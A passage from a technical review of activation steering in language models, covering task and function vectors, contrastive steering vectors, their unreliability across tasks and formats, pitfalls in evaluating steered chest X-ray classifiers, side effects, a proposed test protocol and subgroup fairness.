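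The vectors worked on some tasks but had almost no effect on others that the models could perform with demonstrations. In Llama, the average correctness mark stayed below 3 even at the best layer. Format marks were higher, which suggests that the vector often conveyed what kind of answer to give but not how to find it.

The vector succeeded on some inputs, such as "It's crucial to save water", which the model had to rewrite as a command. It replied "Save water", exactly as it did with demonstrations. The vector failed when the task was to sort items by type. Given "Banana, Pen, Shark", the model with demonstrations labelled the banana a fruit and the pen a writing instrument, but the model with the vector repeated the three words in different orders. In Qwen, the vectors worked on single-step changes, such as turning a statement into a question, and failed on tasks that combine several steps,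 such as sorting a list or matching names to attributes.

One injection was enough for Llama to translate a whole sentence into French, so the length of the answer is not the main obstacle. In translation, the model keeps applying the same rule, whereas each of the three items in the sorting task needs a different label.

To locate the missing information, Tikhonov and colleagues had Llama convert car advertisements into records with a colour, a city and a model, always in that order. While Llama wrote a record without demonstrations, they replaced its current hidden state at layer 15 with one from a finished record in a prompt with demonstrations. They tried the state from every token of that record and noted which states led to the right next word.

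In the example they present, the states were specific to their place in the record. After the colour, Llama wrote the next field name, "city", only when given the state from the comma before "city". The state from the next comma led to "model" instead, at the point where that was correct. To fill in the colour, Llama needed the state from the colon after "color". To write the colon after a field name, it could use the state from any field name, because that step is the same for all three fields. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that the state at a comma supports only the next part of an answer.

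### Rules that no single example shows

Some one-step tasks cannot fit into one blended example. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied rules with a boundary, such as "answer 1 if the string has more than five characters, otherwise 0". One labelled string is compatible with many boundaries, so the model has to compare several labelled strings.

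Averaging such examples destroys the information needed to recover the rule. In Zheng and colleagues' illustration, the points (1, 3) and (2, 4) have the label 0, and (3, 2) and (4, 1) have the label 1. Their average is the point (2.5, 2.5) with the label 0.5.

They therefore looked for the task in the hidden state at the answer token that ends each demonstration. This state contains information about the demonstration. They call these states local task vectors and Hendel's single vector global. To test the local vectors, they recorded them from one prompt, then built a second prompt with other demonstrations and random answers and replaced the hidden states at all its answer tokens with the recorded ones.

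The table gives accuracies for Llama 3 8B. For each kind of vector, it shows the better of two results, one with vectors from a single prompt and one with vectors averaged over many prompts.

| Task | Demonstrations | Global vector | Local vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the string longer than five characters? (random letters) | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Is the second coordinate at least as large as the first? (16 demonstrations) | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
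| Is the digit at least 5? | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Capital of a country | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Antonym | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The global vector scores not far above the 0.50 or so expected from guessing between the two labels on the boundary tasks, and the local vectors recover part of the difference. Both kinds of vector work on capitals and antonyms. When Zheng and colleagues erased the demonstrations' answer tokens in ordinary prompts, accuracy on capitals hardly changed until none were left, but accuracy on string lengths declined gradually as each answer was erased. Any one demonstration is apparently enough to identify the capitals task, while every labelled string helps to locate the boundary in the string-length task.

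One exception is Vicuna 7B, a model based on Llama, in which the averaged global vector scored 0.80 on the coordinate task, well above the score with demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues cannot explain the differences between models. Local vectors have little practical use as a replacement for examples, because the model still has to process a prompt with just as many dummy demonstrations.

### A change of format

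A vector may also fail because the question is written in a different form from the prompts it came from. Todd and colleagues had moved function vectors between prompts with different labels and punctuation. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson varied the prompts more, expressing seven relations, including antonyms and plurals, as open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

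Function vectors from open and multiple-choice questions about the same relation were nearly orthogonal. In Llama 3.1 70B, the vectors grouped by question type rather than by relation, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 within a type. A function vector for antonyms taken from open questions therefore represents antonyms in that format more than antonyms in general.

Opiełka and colleagues offer concept vectors as a more stable alternative. They collected every head's output on 1,050 prompts and calculated the cosine similarity for every pair of prompts. They then gave each pair the value 1 if both prompts expressed the same relation and 0 if they didn't, whatever the format. A head's score is the rank correlation between the two sets of values:

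score(h) = ρ(similarity of h's outputs, same relation or not).

A high score means the head responds similarly to antonyms regardless of format. The concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads. These heads were in similar layers to the heads that form function vectors, but the two top-20 sets shared at most four heads in any model.

To compare the vectors, Opiełka and colleagues used ambiguous prompts with three antonym pairs followed by two English-to-French translations. Without an added vector, Llama 3.1 70B tended towards the French word for "salty" when given the query "salty", and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The table shows which next tokens gained the most when the researchers added an antonym vector.

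| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open questions in French | "su" (+31) and "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple-choice questions | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The tokens "su" and "dou" begin the French words "sucré" and "doux", which both mean sweet. The opening bracket begins an answer such as "(a)". The function vectors therefore reproduced the language or layout of their source prompts along with the relation.

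Over all seven relations, function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but steadier effects. Concept vectors hardly worked in zero-shot prompts. They can strengthen a relation that the prompt already demonstrates but cannot introduce one, so they cannot replace examples. For now, a system that receives questions in several formats needs a function vector for each format.

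### Differences between models

The early studies each used only a few models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) repeated those studies' methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used 11 tasks, such as antonyms, capitals and translation. For each combination of model and task, they calculated what share of its five-demonstration accuracy the model could reach with the vector and no demonstrations. The next table gives the percentage of combinations that passed each threshold.

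| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, usual settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, settings searched | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Hendel's task vector | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

Even these figures are optimistic. Da Silva and colleagues report results from the best layer in every case, and for the second row they also tried eight different head counts and eight scales, which makes 2,048 combinations for a model with 32 layers. They compared these on 50 test words per task, so the best result is partly luck.

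A few heads were enough to convey the task in some models but not in others. For capitals in Mistral 7B v0.3, the function vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, an eighth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. Translation out of English usually needed more heads than translation into it. Further training to follow instructions tended to help function vectors and hurt Hendel's vectors.

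Da Silva and colleagues looked for a cause in the number of layers and heads, the vocabulary, the type of attention and other architectural features, but found no clear pattern. All seven models with at least 13 billion parameters worked reasonably well with Hendel's vector, but size alone doesn't reliably predict performance. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on antonyms, the averaged global vector scored 0.13 in Pythia 2.8B, 0.80 in Pythia 6.9B and 0.14 in Pythia 12B. A good result in one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even within the same family.

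### Inputs that move the wrong way

A vector that works on average can still make things worse for particular inputs. The most detailed evidence concerns contrastive vectors for attitudes and character traits, which have no right answers in the sense that "Corn →" does. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used 40 sets of questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the trait. For each question they measured

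m = score of the answer with the trait − score of the other answer,

using the model's scores before it converts them to probabilities. They varied the vector's scale from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to m. The slope of this line is the steerability. If it is negative, adding the vector makes the trait less likely, and the question is anti-steerable.

An average can hide anti-steerable questions. Suppose a vector raises m by 2 on six questions and lowers it by 1 on four. The mean change is +0.8, although m moved the wrong way on 40% of the questions. Tan and colleagues found that in several of the sets, almost half of the questions were anti-steerable for Llama 2 7B Chat.

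Part of the variation came from irrelevant details. The slope depended on whether the answer with the trait was labelled A or B, and on whether it was "Yes" or "No", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced these labels when they made the vectors. Correcting for the model's ordinary preference for one label wouldn't remove this bias, because the bias is in how far the vector moves the answer.

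They also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Vectors that had worked without the instructions mostly still worked, but less well on average, especially in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. The vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the instructions. This is inconvenient because people usually want a steering vector to produce behaviour that the model does not already show.

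Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used 36 of these sets of questions and Llama 2 7B Chat to look for warning signs in the activations that form the vector. The vector moved the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets. Changing the prompts used to make the vectors did not help much. Seven kinds of prompt gave vectors that performed about equally well, even though their cosine similarities were as low as 0.07.

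Two measurements did predict success. One is directional agreement. For each training question i, let d(i) be the activation with the trait's answer minus the activation with the other answer, and let s be the steering vector, which is the mean of all the d(i). Then

agreement = mean over i of cos(d(i), s).

If two questions give differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), their mean is (3, 0) and the agreement is 0.95. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the mean is (1, 0) and the agreement is 0.32, because the mean's direction isn't close to that of either difference.

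The other measurement is separability. Braun and colleagues project the activations onto the steering direction and calculate

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √[(σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2],

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of activations with and without the trait, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. With averages of 1 and −1 and standard deviations of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. With standard deviations of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap a great deal. Higher agreement and higher separability both went with larger effects and fewer anti-steerable questions.

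*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) argues that adding one fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly. This is plausible, but low agreement could also come from training questions that do not capture the trait consistently, and the measurements detect a poor fit without identifying its cause.

Braun and colleagues expect their results to carry over to function vectors, but they tested only contrastive vectors, in one model. Their figures also count every fall in m, even one from 5 to 4, which would leave the model's answer unchanged. The damage is easier to see on tasks with right answers. Woo and colleagues' function vector lowered Gemma 2's accuracy on true and false statements by 5.6 percentage points, so at least 5.6% of all its answers must have changed from right to wrong. The true share could be much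 higher, because each wrong answer the vector corrected would have offset a new mistake.

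## What must be tested before a task vector is deployed?

A vector can fail on particular inputs, and it can also raise a model's average score without making the model better at its task. This happens easily when software makes decisions by comparing a number from the model with a cut-off. A vector that raises every number changes the decisions, and can therefore improve the average score, even if the model separates the two kinds of case no better than before.

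*Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in three models that read chest X-rays, testing whether contrastive vectors make them better at recognising pneumonia. The prompts still state the question, so the vectors adjust the task rather than specify it on their own, but the same tests suit any vector meant to make answers more accurate.

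### Three models and three vectors

The models were MedGemma, with 4 billion parameters, and NV-Reason and CheXOne, with 3 billion each. Each model received an X-ray and the question whether the patient had pneumonia, with the instruction to answer only "Yes" or "No". Farina's group did not read the generated answers. They took the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token and compared them:

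score = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)].

An image counted as positive if its score exceeded a threshold.

The test set contained 624 X-rays of children, 390 with pneumonia and 234 without. The researchers used 100 development images to choose each vector's layer and scale, from five layers and nine scales between 1 and 500, and another 100 to choose thresholds. They used no test images to make these choices.

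The researchers made each contrastive vector from 30 positive and 30 negative inputs, scaled it to length 1 and added it at every token position.

| Vector | Positive inputs | Negative inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia text | Statements that pneumonia is present | Statements that it is absent |
| Image | X-rays with pneumonia, plus the question | Normal X-rays, plus the same question |
| Answer bias | Affirmative prompts in the style of "Yes" | Negative prompts in the style of "No" |

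The answer-bias vector is a control because its inputs were chosen for their "Yes" or "No" style, not for pneumonia. If it helps as much as the other two, a push towards "Yes" is enough to explain the gain. As further controls, the researchers reversed each vector and tried 20 random vectors at the same layer and scale.

### How a large gain disappeared

The main measure was F1, which combines correct positive calls (TP), false alarms (FP) and missed cases (FN):

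F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that finds no cases. These are the results for MedGemma:

| Vector | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | F1 with calibrated thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.576 | 0.891 |
| Pneumonia text | 0.868 | 0.885 |
| Image | 0.859 | 0.899 |
| Answer bias | 0.873 | 0.887 |

In the first column, the answer-bias vector does slightly better than the pneumonia vector, so the pneumonia vector's large apparent gain in diagnosis may have nothing to do with pneumonia.

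The second column uses a calibrated threshold, a cut-off chosen on separate development data for each condition. With this threshold, MedGemma scores 0.891 without any vector, higher than any steered result in the first column. Adding the image vector raises the score by 0.008, but the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from −0.026 to 0.039. The intervals for the other two vectors also include zero.

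Suppose a model gives two healthy patients scores of 0.10 and 0.20, and two patients with pneumonia scores of 0.30 and 0.40. At a threshold of 0.5, the model misses both cases, and F1 is 0. A vector that adds 0.25 to every score puts both sick patients above 0.5 and leaves both healthy ones below it, so F1 rises to 1. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would have achieved the same without a vector, because the model already scored the sick patients higher than the healthy ones.

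CheXOne also showed no reliable improvement. Its best result came from the pneumonia text, which raised calibrated F1 from 0.853 to 0.867, with an interval for the change of −0.046 to 0.063. These intervals somewhat understate the uncertainty. Farina and colleagues calculated them by repeatedly resampling the images and choosing the threshold again, but they kept the vector, layer and scale fixed. The intervals therefore leave out the uncertainty from picking the best of 45 settings on only 100 images.

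### The one positive result

In NV-Reason, calibrated F1 rose from 0.769 to 0.862 with the pneumonia text and to 0.873 with the image vector, and both intervals were above zero. The starting value needs a closer look. A program that answers "Yes" to all 624 images would find all 390 cases and raise 234 false alarms, so its score would be

F1 = 780 / (780 + 234) = 780 / 1,014 = 0.769.

The unsteered model thus scored no higher than a program that ignores the image. Its calibrated threshold was probably so low that every image passed.

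With the image vector, NV-Reason correctly identified 377 of the 390 cases (a sensitivity of 0.967) and 137 of the 234 healthy children (a specificity of 0.585). This is better than answering "Yes" every time, but still slightly worse than MedGemma without a vector.

The poor starting value may also come from the answer format. NV-Reason's developers trained it to reason before giving a diagnosis (*Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, 2025), so "Yes" and "No" are unlikely first words. To check this, Farina and colleagues added the probabilities of the two words. The sum was almost 1 in CheXOne and very low in unsteered NV-Reason.

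This problem is not visible in the score. If P(Yes) is 0.00006 and P(No) is 0.00004, the score is 0.6, the same as if the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, even though 99.99% of the probability is on other words.

With the vectors, the two words had a combined probability of 0.0002 for answer bias, 0.05 for the pneumonia text and 0.25 for the image vector. The vectors therefore probably raise F1 partly by making NV-Reason more likely to answer in the requested form. The researchers acknowledge that a different prompt, a few examples or a restriction on the output might have done this too. One could also let the model finish its reasoning and then score its answer.

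The area under the precision-recall curve also casts doubt on whether the image vector improved the diagnosis itself. It summarises how well the scores rank sick patients above healthy ones, without depending on one threshold. In NV-Reason it was 0.916 for the pneumonia text, 0.886 for the answer-bias control and 0.864 for the image vector. The control ranked the images slightly better than the image vector did, although its F1 was only 0.798. The control's threshold was so low that the model classified just 39 healthy children as healthy, and a better threshold would have narrowed the difference in F1. The interval for the control's gain in F1 was also above zero, from 0.018 to 0.091.

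The pneumonia text shows the strongest evidence of a disease-specific effect, since it ranked the images better than the control did. Settling whether the effect is disease-specific would require the same measure for the unsteered model, but the table of calibrated results doesn't include it.

### From the test set to a clinic

In the test set, 62.5% of the children had pneumonia. Few clinics see such a high share, and it strongly affects what a positive result means. If p is the prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, then the share of positive calls that are right is

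precision = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

For NV-Reason with the image vector, this gives

0.967 × 0.625 / (0.967 × 0.625 + 0.415 × 0.375) ≈ 0.80.

At a prevalence of 5%, it gives

0.967 × 0.05 / (0.967 × 0.05 + 0.415 × 0.95) ≈ 0.11.

Of 1,000 patients at that clinic, 50 would have pneumonia. The system would flag 48 of them, along with 394 of the 950 patients without pneumonia. F1 would fall from 0.873 to about 0.20, even with the same model and vector. A negative result would be more useful than a positive one, because fewer than two of the roughly 557 patients the system cleared would have pneumonia.

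Models with similar F1 scores on the test set can also perform very differently in practice. MedGemma with the image vector had a sensitivity of 0.923 and a specificity of 0.782, and its F1 was only 0.026 higher than NV-Reason's. Among 1,000 patients at 5% prevalence, it would raise 207 false alarms, compared with 394 for NV-Reason, but miss about two more cases.

These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new setting, but these may differ if, for example, the patients are adults or have milder disease. The threshold should change as well, because a cut-off that maximises F1 where most patients are ill produces too many false alarms where few patients are ill.

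### What the controls rule out

Random vectors show how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. In CheXOne, at a threshold of 0.5, all three task vectors gave F1 scores within or near the range of the random vectors. MedGemma's pneumonia text vector did better than the random vectors but brought no gain after calibration, so its direction evidently affected the scores without improving the diagnosis.

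This comparison has some weaknesses. Each real vector used the best of 45 settings, while the random vectors were tested only at the setting chosen for the real one. The comparison also used only the fixed threshold, so it cannot show whether random vectors would have raised NV-Reason's calibrated F1. With only 20 random vectors, a real vector that was no better than a random one would still come first among the 21 about 5% of the time.

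*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) examined what such controls can establish. A random vector is almost at right angles to the vector under test, so the two share very little. A stricter control uses the same pairs of examples but reverses the sign of each pair's difference with probability one half. This should remove the concept while keeping the rest of the method the same.

In practice, shuffling often keeps much of the concept too. If every pair had the same difference d, shuffling would mix copies of d and −d, and unless these cancelled out, rescaling the result would give either the original vector or its reverse. In a test of an anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3 14B, about a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original. None of 320 random vectors matched the original's effect, but four of 320 shuffled vectors exceeded it, and all four had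 similarities above 0.8. A vector that fails to beat its shuffled versions may therefore still be specific, so Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these similarities with the result.

They also changed how they set the strength of the controls, because two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. They adjusted each control until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text as much as the real vector did.

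None of these controls shows whether a vector represents a meaning or only the label that stood for it. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions about social norms in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* When they made the vectors, A meant "taboo", B meant "normal" and C meant "expected". They then reassigned the letters but kept the vectors fixed. A vector that represents "expected" should favour whichever letter now has that meaning.

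Averaged over four models, the vectors followed the old letters more than the meanings in all five reassignments. With the original letters, the push towards the intended answer was 4.63 on a scale of log probabilities. When A, B and C were reassigned to mean "expected", "taboo" and "normal", the push towards the old letters was still 3.00, while the push towards the right meaning was −0.33. The preference for old letters appeared mainly in later layers, so choosing the layer with the best multiple-choice score could select for it by accident. On a set of moral judgements, however, the vectors followed the meaning overall.

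One could ask the model whether an X-ray is free of pneumonia. A vector that represents the disease should then make "No" more likely, while a vector that represents the word "Yes" would still favour "Yes". Farina and colleagues did not try this.

Tests of an image classifier should also check that it uses the images. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues asked several systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. One model answered "Yes" whatever the X-ray showed. Four others did use the X-ray, but when the researchers swapped it for one with the opposite label, the models repeated about half of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong. The same swap would show whether a vector makes a model rely more on the X-ray or on its priors.

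### Damage to other abilities

A vector that improves performance on one task may worsen it on others. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, studied this with contrastive vectors for seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each vector and each direction, Raj chose the scale that changed the behaviour most while keeping the loss of accuracy within a limit on each of three multiple-choice benchmarks. The limit applied to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy. Raj then fixed the setting and tested it on new questions.

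| Permitted loss | Settings that used the vector, out of 56 | Settings that passed again on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 percentage points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 percentage points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

With the strictest limit, the best choice in 32 of 56 cases was not to steer. The effects on behaviour carried over to new questions, averaging 0.125 during selection and 0.124 afterwards. Losses on the benchmarks caused most of the failures.

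Some of these failures may be due to chance. Suppose a vector changes 4% of the answers on 1,500 questions, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. Accuracy stays the same, but the confidence interval for the change still reaches down to about −1 point. Enforcing a one-point limit on accuracy loss therefore requires more than 1,500 questions.

The more serious problem is damage that the chosen benchmarks don't measure. Raj selected the settings to protect the multiple-choice scores, but with the 3-point limit, accuracy on written mathematics problems still fell by 10.24 points on average. This average comes from only 64 problems, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 settings. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, especially with stronger vectors.

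Steering can sharply lower even multiple-choice scores. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares methods in Llama 3.3 70B. When used to steer honesty at the strength chosen for use, one method lowered the model's score by 16 points on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. The method was meant to intervene only where needed, but its rule classified ordinary text as insufficiently honest. Another method kept the score within about three points of the original.

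A task vector affects the model only where the software injects it, so the tests need to cover everything the model does while the vector is active, as well as cases where the software injects it for the wrong query.

### Written answers

Most of these tests compare the probabilities of a few fixed answers. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) points out that this differs from real use, where the effect has to last for a whole reply. Raj tested the same frozen vectors on written replies, which a language model rated from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour:

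| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only the sycophancy vector worked as intended both when added and when subtracted. Adding the refusal vector did not increase refusals, and the hallucination vector slightly increased hallucination either way. In 12 of 288 comparisons, at least one reply did not end within 4,096 tokens, a failure that no multiple-choice test can reveal. Raj did not check the ratings against human judgement.

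Gao and colleagues compared people's judgments of 180 replies with those of a panel of three language models and found close agreement. They also found that multiple-choice tests and tests of written replies can disagree in either direction. In two Llama 2 models, a refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but did not increase refusals in written replies. A sycophancy vector failed the multiple-choice test but made written replies more sycophantic.

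Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, found such side effects when they used directions from a sparse autoencoder to steer a model that writes radiology reports. They had a language model compare the reports generated with and without each vector for 7,906 studies. Unintended changes were more common than intended ones. Even with the most selective vector, only 11.3% of reports showed only the intended change. In one case, a vector meant to make the model mention that staff had reported a finding by telephone made it add a collapsed lung and fluid on the left side.

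An overall quality score can rise while the number of errors grows. Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, steered three report-writing models and improved the average score of each. For one of them, RadVLM, they also counted clinically significant errors in 3,314 reports:

| Error | Without steering | With steering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
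| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 | +1,112 |
| Missed finding | 7,888 | 7,234 | −654 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 | +168 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 | +72 |
| All types, including comparisons | 15,379 | 16,014 | +635 |

The score, called GREEN, nevertheless rose from 27.7 to 28.8. It divides the number of correct findings by the total of correct findings and errors, so recovering a missed finding raises it more than adding a false one lowers it. A report with two correct findings and two missed ones scores 2/4 = 0.5. If steering recovers one of the missed findings and invents another, the score rises to 3/5 = 0.6, although there are still two errors. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a false finding is compared with a missed one, which a clinic has to decide for itself.

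In *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the group that studied Gemma 3) tried to remove references to earlier X-rays, such as "no interval change", from reports based on a single image. In BiomedGPT, a simple vector hardly reduced these false comparisons (from 0.2373 to 0.2354 on a detector's scale) but lowered the F1 for clinical findings from 0.2242 to 0.1720. A vector designed to separate references to the past from the findings themselves did better on both, reducing the false comparisons to 0.1889 and raising the F1 to 0.3208. In a second model, this vector made both measures slightly worse.

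When they fed the improved vector to BiomedGPT as an extra input token at a strength of zero, two measures of false comparisons did not change, but the F1 for findings rose to 0.2950. This is puzzling because, if zero strength means no steering, nearly three quarters of the reported gain in F1 has some other cause.

### A test protocol

The studies above show that each of these problems occurs, but none runs all the tests that would catch them. The following protocol is a recommendation that builds on the minimum Farina and colleagues propose for medical models, which includes calibrated thresholds, all their controls and free-text answers. It also draws on *FaithSteer-BENCH* (by Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026, who are not the developers of STAVE), which requires a vector to have the intended effect, preserve other abilities and withstand changes to the prompt, all at one fixed scale.

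Before testing, the developers should write down what the vector is for, how they will measure success and what gain would be worthwhile. They need separate datasets for making the vector, choosing the layer and scale, choosing the threshold, and the final test, with all images of one patient in the same dataset. If the vector fails the final test, a revised version needs new test data. Trying fewer layers makes it less likely that one will look good by chance. *Sweep Less, Steer More* reports that, for most behaviours, the layers with the highest separability d′ are at or near the best layer, so developers could try only those.

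The next test should compare the vector with simpler solutions that use the same data: a new threshold, a better written instruction, demonstrations in the prompt, and fine-tuning with a method such as LoRA. Farina's group compared their vectors only with a new threshold. For a vector that replaces demonstrations, comparing it with a written instruction is especially important, because almost any method does better than a prompt like "Corn →", which doesn't state the task.

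Developers should first run the model with the vector scaled to zero, which must reproduce the unsteered results exactly. They should also test random vectors, with a separate search for a layer, scale and threshold for each one. With 99 random vectors, 45 settings and 100 images, the search takes about 446,000 single-token runs, which is practical for a small model. Developers should also reverse the vector, build an answer-bias vector, change the answer words and, for image models, swap the images. If the decision depends on the probabilities of certain words, they should report the total probability of those words.

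Prompts vary in real use, so the frozen vector needs testing with different wording and instructions. In Ding and colleagues' tests on Llama 2 7B Chat, a contrastive vector raised the score on a hallucination task from 0.59 to 0.78, but the steered score was only 0.67 when the prompt also assigned the model a role. Their benchmark has only multiple-choice questions, so it would need written tasks as well.

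For written output, developers should count each type of error separately and have specialists read a sample. An automatic judge can help if it agrees with people on the task being tested. The judge Luo and colleagues tried failed their check against human ratings, so they treated the results that relied on it as descriptive only.

Finally, the vector should be tested on data from other sites without any adjustment. Results so far are mixed. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues applied RadVLM's settings unchanged to a second collection of X-rays, the quality score rose by 3.8 points and the total number of errors fell by 713. In *SteerCheck*, a vector's effect on answer scores carried over to independent data in one model, but accuracy did not improve in any model tested. If a site chooses its own threshold after this test, it should report results before and after the change.

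Such a test needs far more images when the disease is rare. At a prevalence of 5%, a site would have to collect about 7,800 X-rays to include as many pneumonia cases as Farina's test set has among its 624 X-rays. The site should also record each patient's age and sex and the scanner used, details that the public copy of that dataset lacks.

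## How would uneven performance across subgroups be found?

The inputs that a vector moves the wrong way may come mostly from one group of people. Checking this requires separate results for each group. Farina and colleagues could not report these for pneumonia because they had no demographic data.

### How one vector can serve groups unequally

A recorded vector is an average, so it mostly reflects the groups that supplied most of the examples. If the best vector is (1, 0) for group A and (0, 1) for group B, and 90% of the examples come from A, the average is (0.9, 0.1). Its cosine similarity is 0.99 with A's best vector but only 0.11 with B's.

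The labels of the examples also matter. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) gave commercial image-text models labelled photographs of skin lesions and varied how often the lesions of light-skinned and dark-skinned patients were malignant. The models learned these rates, and their average predictions for the two groups moved apart by up to 30 percentage points. The experiment used 2024 models and prompts rather than vectors, but a vector recorded from such prompts could carry the same association.

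Even with well-chosen examples, a vector may move the groups' scores by different amounts. Here is an invented case with one typical score for each kind of patient:

| | A, healthy | A, ill | B, healthy | B, ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| With vector | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

A threshold of 0.3 classifies everyone correctly without the vector. Once the vector is added, the threshold must be between 0.50 and 0.70 for A and between 0.25 and 0.45 for B, so no single threshold works for both. If most of the development data come from A, calibration will probably set the threshold near 0.6, and the system will then miss every ill patient in B.

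### Task vectors in different languages

No study appears to have reported a task vector's accuracy by dialect, age, sex or scanner. The closest results are broken down by language. In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 8B name the emotions in sentences from five languages. They made a function vector from demonstrations in each language and injected it into prompts that described the task but contained no demonstrations. The table shows F1 in per cent, averaged over the emotions.

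| Language | No vector | Vector from the same language | Vector from English | Five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 66.6 |
| German | 16.9 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 64.1 |
| Chinese | 18.4 | 43.5 | 44.2 | 54.1 |
| Spanish | 41.4 | 62.8 | 62.4 | 71.6 |
| Russian | 52.5 | 74.5 | 72.1 | 73.9 |

The vectors helped in every language, by 17 to 25 points, yet German still ended more than 30 points below Russian. Replacing the demonstrations with a vector from the same language did not lower the score in Russian but lowered it by 22 points in German. The average loss across the five languages is about 11 points, which is far from the result in either Russian or German.

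Some of this difference may come from the scoring. A sentence can express several emotions, but Xue and colleagues evaluated only the first token of the answer without demonstrations, compared with up to ten tokens with them. The one-token limit would seem to lower scores more for languages whose sentences often have several labels. Each language also has its own set of sentences, and some sets may be harder.

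A group can also gain a lot and still be far behind. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) made vectors for translating English words into French, German or Spanish and tested them on ten target languages. The correct translation rose in the models' ranking of possible next tokens for all ten, and it rose most for Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and Chinese, where it had started lowest. But as Laiyk and colleagues point out, a word that rises from rank 10,000 to rank 5,000 is still far from being the model's answer.

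### Steering race and gender to measure bias

Accuracy gaps between patient groups are a known problem in medical imaging, even when no activation vector is used. In *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL 7B on recognising glaucoma in images of the eye. Its overall accuracy was 64.9%, but the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy differed by 5 percentage points when patients were grouped by gender, 11 by race and 13 by ethnicity.

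Steering can be used to examine whether a model's decisions depend on such attributes. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, made vectors for gender and race and applied them in four simulated tasks: criminal trials, credit scoring, university admissions and medical questions. These vectors change how strongly the model represents a person as, for example, female or black, but they don't specify a task, and the prompt stays the same.

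The researchers removed explicit mentions of the attribute from the prompt where they could, then changed the hidden state h to

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv.

Here v̂ is the vector v scaled to length 1, and ρ measures how far h already lies along it, relative to neutral texts. Subtracting ρv̂ makes every input start from the same neutral point. The bias score is the slope of a straight line fitted to the model's decisions as λ varies from −1 (masculine or white) to 1 (feminine or black).

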